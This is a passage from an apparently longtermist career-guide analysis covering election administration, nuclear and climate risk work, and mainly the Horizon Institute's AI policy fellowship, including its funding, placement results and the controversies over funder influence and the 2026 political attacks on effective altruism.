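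Those local jobs can be unpleasant. In a 2025 survey cited by the League of Women Voters (2026), 38% of local election officials said they had personally faced hostility. Funding is also uncertain. In September 2025, *Voter Registration Database Security* (Flemke, Tan and Upchurch, 2025) described concern among some officials and experts that federal help with security had stopped, while the Center for Tech and Civic Life, in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), welcomed a "dramatic increase" in election security funding in Congress's proposed 2026 budget. Longtermists have reason to consider this work because skilled staff are useful at every election, whether or not a reform campaign succeeds. However, most of the work prevents ordinary failures, and only a small part is relevant to whether a democracy survives.

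### Peace and nuclear risk

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit that Ted Turner and Sam Nunn founded in 2001, employs policy analysts, technical specialists and people who organise talks between governments. One of its best-known projects is an international reserve of reactor fuel. In 2006 it offered the International Atomic Energy Agency $50 million, backed by the investor Warren Buffett, on condition that governments contributed another $100 million. Governments contributed the money, and Russia agreed to let shipments cross its territory. The reserve, in Kazakhstan, received its first uranium in 2019.

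A country that can buy from the reserve in an emergency has less reason to build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for a bomb. No one can count the plants that countries decided not to build, so the benefit is uncertain. But the project shows how a private organisation can get rival governments to cooperate on something specific, which the 2020 entry on "international cooperation and peace" did not explain.

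Nuclear policy has lost some of its private funding. The MacArthur Foundation, long the largest donor, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Open Philanthropy's 2025 list of focus areas included AI and biosecurity but not nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. With less funding, one more capable analyst might matter more here than in a better-funded field, but there are also fewer posts. Analysts outside government can achieve little on arms control while the US and Russia are unwilling to negotiate. Technical knowledge of weapons and treaties, or experience in a foreign ministry, would help a person stay useful until talks resume.

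### Extreme climate risk

Climate policy as a whole already receives a lot of attention and funding. The International Energy Agency estimated that investment in clean energy, including power grids and efficiency, would reach about $2.2 trillion in 2025. Many longtermists also doubt that climate change alone could end civilisation, so they give it lower priority than AI or engineered pandemics. The case is stronger for work on the worst climate outcomes, especially those that could not be reversed for centuries.

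In 2025 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder, committed £81 million over five years to forecasting climate tipping points. The programme aims to build an early warning system for the melting of the Greenland ice sheet and the collapse of a major North Atlantic current system. The agency employs technical and operations staff, as well as programme directors, who choose a problem and decide which teams to fund. The teams need oceanographers, engineers and climate modellers.

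The programme's budget of about £16 million a year is in the same range as the US election commission's. The programme would suit a scientist better than a policy generalist, though a scientist who didn't join might be easy to replace, since oceanography already attracts many good people. A generalist could instead help decide what governments should do with a warning. A farm ministry with no plan for colder winters could do little with a forecast that an Atlantic current may collapse within decades, and drafting such a plan takes someone who understands both the probabilities and the ministry.

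## Training and placing people in AI policy

80,000 Hours left AI policy out of its 2020 policy entry because the field was already one of its priority paths. AI policy has since gained programmes that recruit, train and pay newcomers and help them find jobs. The main example is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit whose fellowship pays people to work for a fixed term in a government office or think tank.

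### How Horizon began

Horizon's founders first ran the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy. In 2022 they set up a separate organisation that could pay fellows directly. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million that year for the first group of fellows, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) puts this seed grant at $2.9 million. It adds that Good Ventures, also run by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, counts $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024.

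Open Philanthropy had already funded AI policy research, giving the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. In spring 2023, it gave the RAND Corporation, another think tank, $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was running RAND by then. Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET. Horizon has placed fellows at both think tanks, so Open Philanthropy has sometimes paid for both the fellow and part of the host's research.

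Government was short of technical staff. According to *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Founders Pledge's evaluation for donors, less than 1% of people who complete AI PhDs enter government, where hiring is slow and the pay is much lower than in industry. Congress still had few specialists four years after Horizon began. In October 2026, no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI, according to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026). Moran, a Republican, was about to hire the first.

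### From application to placement

Horizon's call for its 2027 fellows, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), set a deadline of 30 August 2026. Applicants answer written questions, then go through interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. Applicants don't need policy experience, but the strongest usually know a technology well from work, research or private study. Past fellows include engineers, doctors, lawyers and historians.

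Training runs from January to March and lasts ten weeks, according to Rutgers. It is remote and part-time, so fellows can keep their jobs. Fellows learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analysing policy. They finish with a weekend in Washington, where they meet people who work on technology policy.

In April and May, fellows look for a host. They choose which organisations to approach, while Horizon arranges introductions, comments on applications and prepares fellows for interviews. Each fellow has applied for the executive branch, Congress or think tank track. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' work experience and no PhD, can go only to think tanks. Horizon reports that nearly all its fellows find a host and that most get several offers.

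The placement usually starts in the summer, almost a year after the application. Junior fellows serve six months and the others twelve, with a possible second term and a maximum of two years. The basic salary is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, a new level for people with around 12 or more years of experience. Everyone also receives $17,000 towards benefits and $3,000 for professional development.

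Horizon pays these salaries even when the fellow works for the government. As Politico and the Washington Examiner explain, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits cover the pay of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. The host assigns and supervises the fellow's work but does not have to pay the fellow.

A busy office can easily accept a free specialist, so the high matching rate is weak evidence of how much hosts value the fellows. A later job offer is stronger evidence, because the host would have to pay the fellow itself. The Senate Commerce Committee offered a job to its AI fellow, who had worked mostly on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that supports semiconductor manufacturing and research.

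Horizon also has a Career Accelerator for people who don't want or need a full-time placement. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) recommends it to professionals who need money and contacts during a career change of 3 to 12 months. The program is also open to academics who want to do policy projects alongside their research, and to experienced policy staff who want to move into AI.

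### What the results count

Horizon and its evaluators have published several figures over the years, and they measure different things.

| Figure | When | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | At the time of Founders Pledge's evaluation | Fellows placed in policy roles |
| More than 80 | Early 2026 | Fellows given full-time placements since 2022 |
| More than 100 | July 2026 | The community of fellows and alumni |
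| More than 150 | End of 2025 | Career moves across all Horizon's programmes |
| Over 90% | July 2026 | Alumni who moved into full-time policy or government jobs after the fellowship |

The figure of 80 comes from the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* and is the clearest measure of the fellowship's size. The 150 career moves include those of people Horizon helped in other ways, perhaps with much less effort per person.

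Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, the previous year's call for applicants, gave the share of alumni who stay in policy as 100%, but included people in graduate programmes. The later figure of over 90% covers only full-time jobs, so the apparent fall may reflect a stricter count rather than worse results.

Even the stricter figure doesn't show how many careers Horizon changed. Suppose 90 of 100 alumni work in policy. If 60 of them would have found policy jobs without the fellowship, Horizon added 30 people to the field, but if 80 would have, it added only 10. At roughly $150,000 per fellow for one year's pay and stipends, each additional policy career would cost $500,000 in the first case and $1.5 million in the second. These estimates leave out Horizon's other costs and the value of the work fellows do during their placements.

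Many fellows were probably already on their way into policy. According to Georgetown University's *Alumni Profiles*, Brian O'Neil worked at several biotech startups and then took a master's degree at Georgetown to move towards policy. He applied to Horizon on a teacher's recommendation and got a post at a security think tank, with an executive branch placement to follow. Horizon may have found him a better job, or found it sooner, but he had decided to move into policy before he applied.

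Founders Pledge tried to answer this question by interviewing several current and former fellows and other people in US policy. All the fellows it interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, and all planned to stay. This is encouraging, but people who win a sought-after fellowship are likely to credit it with a lot, and they can only guess what they would have done without it. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

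Tracking the applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a better test. If most of them were in similar policy jobs three years later, the fellowship probably made little difference to whether people entered the field. Horizon already interviews and tests its applicants, so it should be able to identify those who came close.

The effect on hosts is just as uncertain and probably varies. A House office with no AI specialist would probably not have hired one without Horizon's offer of a fellow, whereas a think tank with a large AI grant might well have hired someone else, perhaps equally good.

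### Other programmes

Horizon's standard fellowship is slow for a field where AI systems change every few months. In July 2026, Horizon recruited for a second program, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends people to executive branch offices as soon as possible to work on AI security. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists the terms. Applicants must be US citizens, and Horizon prefers people who have held a security clearance. Fellows typically have at least two to six years of relevant experience and earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more. Senior fellows have at least 10 to 15 years and start at $250,000.

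This scheme recruits people who can be useful on their first day, including former officials, instead of training newcomers. It pays enough to compete for some people who would otherwise stay in industry. A recent graduate would have to start with the standard fellowship or elsewhere.

One alternative is GovAI, a think tank that began at Yale University in 2016 and originally had no permanent staff in Washington. GovAI (2026) announced on 13 November 2026 that it had opened an office there and hoped to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens. Its full-time seasonal fellowship lasts three months and took 13 people in autumn 2025 and 17 in summer 2026. A part-time programme teaches AI policy to people who work in Congress, the executive branch or think tanks. Three groups had completed it by November, and a fourth was due to finish in December.

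GovAI's part-time programme avoids some of the uncertainty about Horizon's results because its participants already have policy jobs, so it only needs to teach them about AI. But any improvement in their advice is harder to measure than whether they have a job.

The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that works on science policy, has a fellowship for people with policy ideas about AI safety. The 2026 fellows were chosen from 3,700 applicants, according to the federation's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). Their subjects include how the government should evaluate advanced AI models before using them, and how to strengthen protections against biological threats. The federation wants them to produce detailed proposals that an official could act on.

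The number of applications suggests that the field no longer lacks interested people, although applying takes little effort and some of the 3,700 applicants probably applied to several programmes. Applicants who are well qualified but not exceptional will probably be rejected. Funders may now achieve more by paying for another place on a programme than for another campaign to attract applicants.

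Placement fellowships are much older than AI policy. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and TechCongress has placed technologists there since 2016. Horizon and Open Philanthropy cite both programs as precedents. The programs have also become part of the same funding network. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress, $150,000 to AAAS and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists.

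### The dispute over funded fellows

In October 2023, Politico reported that fellows funded by Open Philanthropy were working for three senators who led the Senate's work on AI legislation, as well as at the Pentagon and the State Department. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He was especially concerned about fellows drafting laws.

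Part of the charge concerned financial ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. An Open Philanthropy programme officer sat on Anthropic's board. Some fellows worked for senators who were considering licences for companies that build advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could cope with licensing, so it would entrench the leading ones. She also feared that a focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and other existing harms.

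Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and leave smaller ones alone. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. These replies weaken the claim that the funders wanted to make money, but they don't address Stretton's main point, because a donor who sincerely wants a law passed also has an interest in who drafts it.

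Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, told Politico that the fellowship does not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk or send fellows to particular congressional offices. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows. However, Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it welcomed "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview.

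Horizon could select fairly and still end up with fellows who worry more about AI than the average technologist does, because people who worry about AI are more likely to apply. These fellows would not need instructions to bring that concern to their work. Host offices make the final decisions, and a spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich stressed that his fellow always worked under senior aides. But a busy senator who relies on one specialist may not know which options the specialist left out.

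Two years later, the Washington Examiner focused on export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. According to Horizon's profiles, one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had supported such controls, and another had researched them at the agency that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give US customers priority in buying the best chips. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

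The Banks case is weak evidence of influence. National security hawks support export controls for their own reasons, so Banks might have introduced the same bill without a fellow. Neither Horizon's critics nor its supporters can show what he would have done otherwise. Horizon told the Examiner that its fellows and donors hold a wide range of political views. The Examiner counted nine fellows who had gone to Republican congressional offices and six who had gone to Democratic ones, and some fellows had published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

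David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suggested full disclosure of where the fellows come from. Naming only Horizon would not achieve this. fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026) reports that Horizon takes no money from governments or corporations, which rules out the most obvious conflicts, but Zwetsloot did not tell Politico what share of its budget came from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's list for 2024 includes $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage giving accounts for other donors, so the tax filings don't reveal whose money it was. Horizon could answer much of the criticism by publishing its large donors and asking hosts to disclose when a fellow has worked on a bill.

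### The 2026 attacks on effective altruism

In September 2026 the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Trump called the fear of AI taking over a hoax. Another adviser, David Sacks, accused organisations linked to the movement of seeking rules that would make the US less competitive. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) connects the campaign with recent calls from AI leaders for slower development. It cites Open Philanthropy, which had by then been renamed Coefficient Giving, as an example of the movement's influence. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) covers the administration's use of memes.

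In 2023, Raji worried that Open Philanthropy's network would help the leading AI companies, whereas the administration later accused the movement of holding the industry back. Both treated concern about catastrophic risk as a sign of belonging to an outside group, which makes it harder for a fellow to raise such a risk without appearing to speak for a faction.

Nolan and Forlini (2026) explain in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* why effective altruism was a convenient target. In a 2024 survey, 70% of the movement's members leaned left, and they were mostly young, white, male and highly educated. But public worry about AI persisted despite the attacks, and 63% of Americans in a Politico poll thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

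The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch effective altruism, defended its record in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He pointed to $1.4 billion in donations to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. This is strong evidence against the view that effective altruists care only about AI, but it doesn't help an official decide whether to host a fellow on AI policy.

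The fellowship is a useful credential that could become a liability for fellows. Horizon publishes their profiles, and its early funding from Open Philanthropy is easy to find. Executive branch placements seem most at risk, because a political appointee can reject a fellow whom a career official would welcome. The deadlines for both of Horizon's 2026 fellowships fell before the September attacks, so the matching round in April and May 2027 will be the first full test of whether agencies have become less willing to take fellows. Placements in Congress may be easier. Moran, who belongs to the president's party, was recruiting his AI specialist a month after the Pentagon's post.
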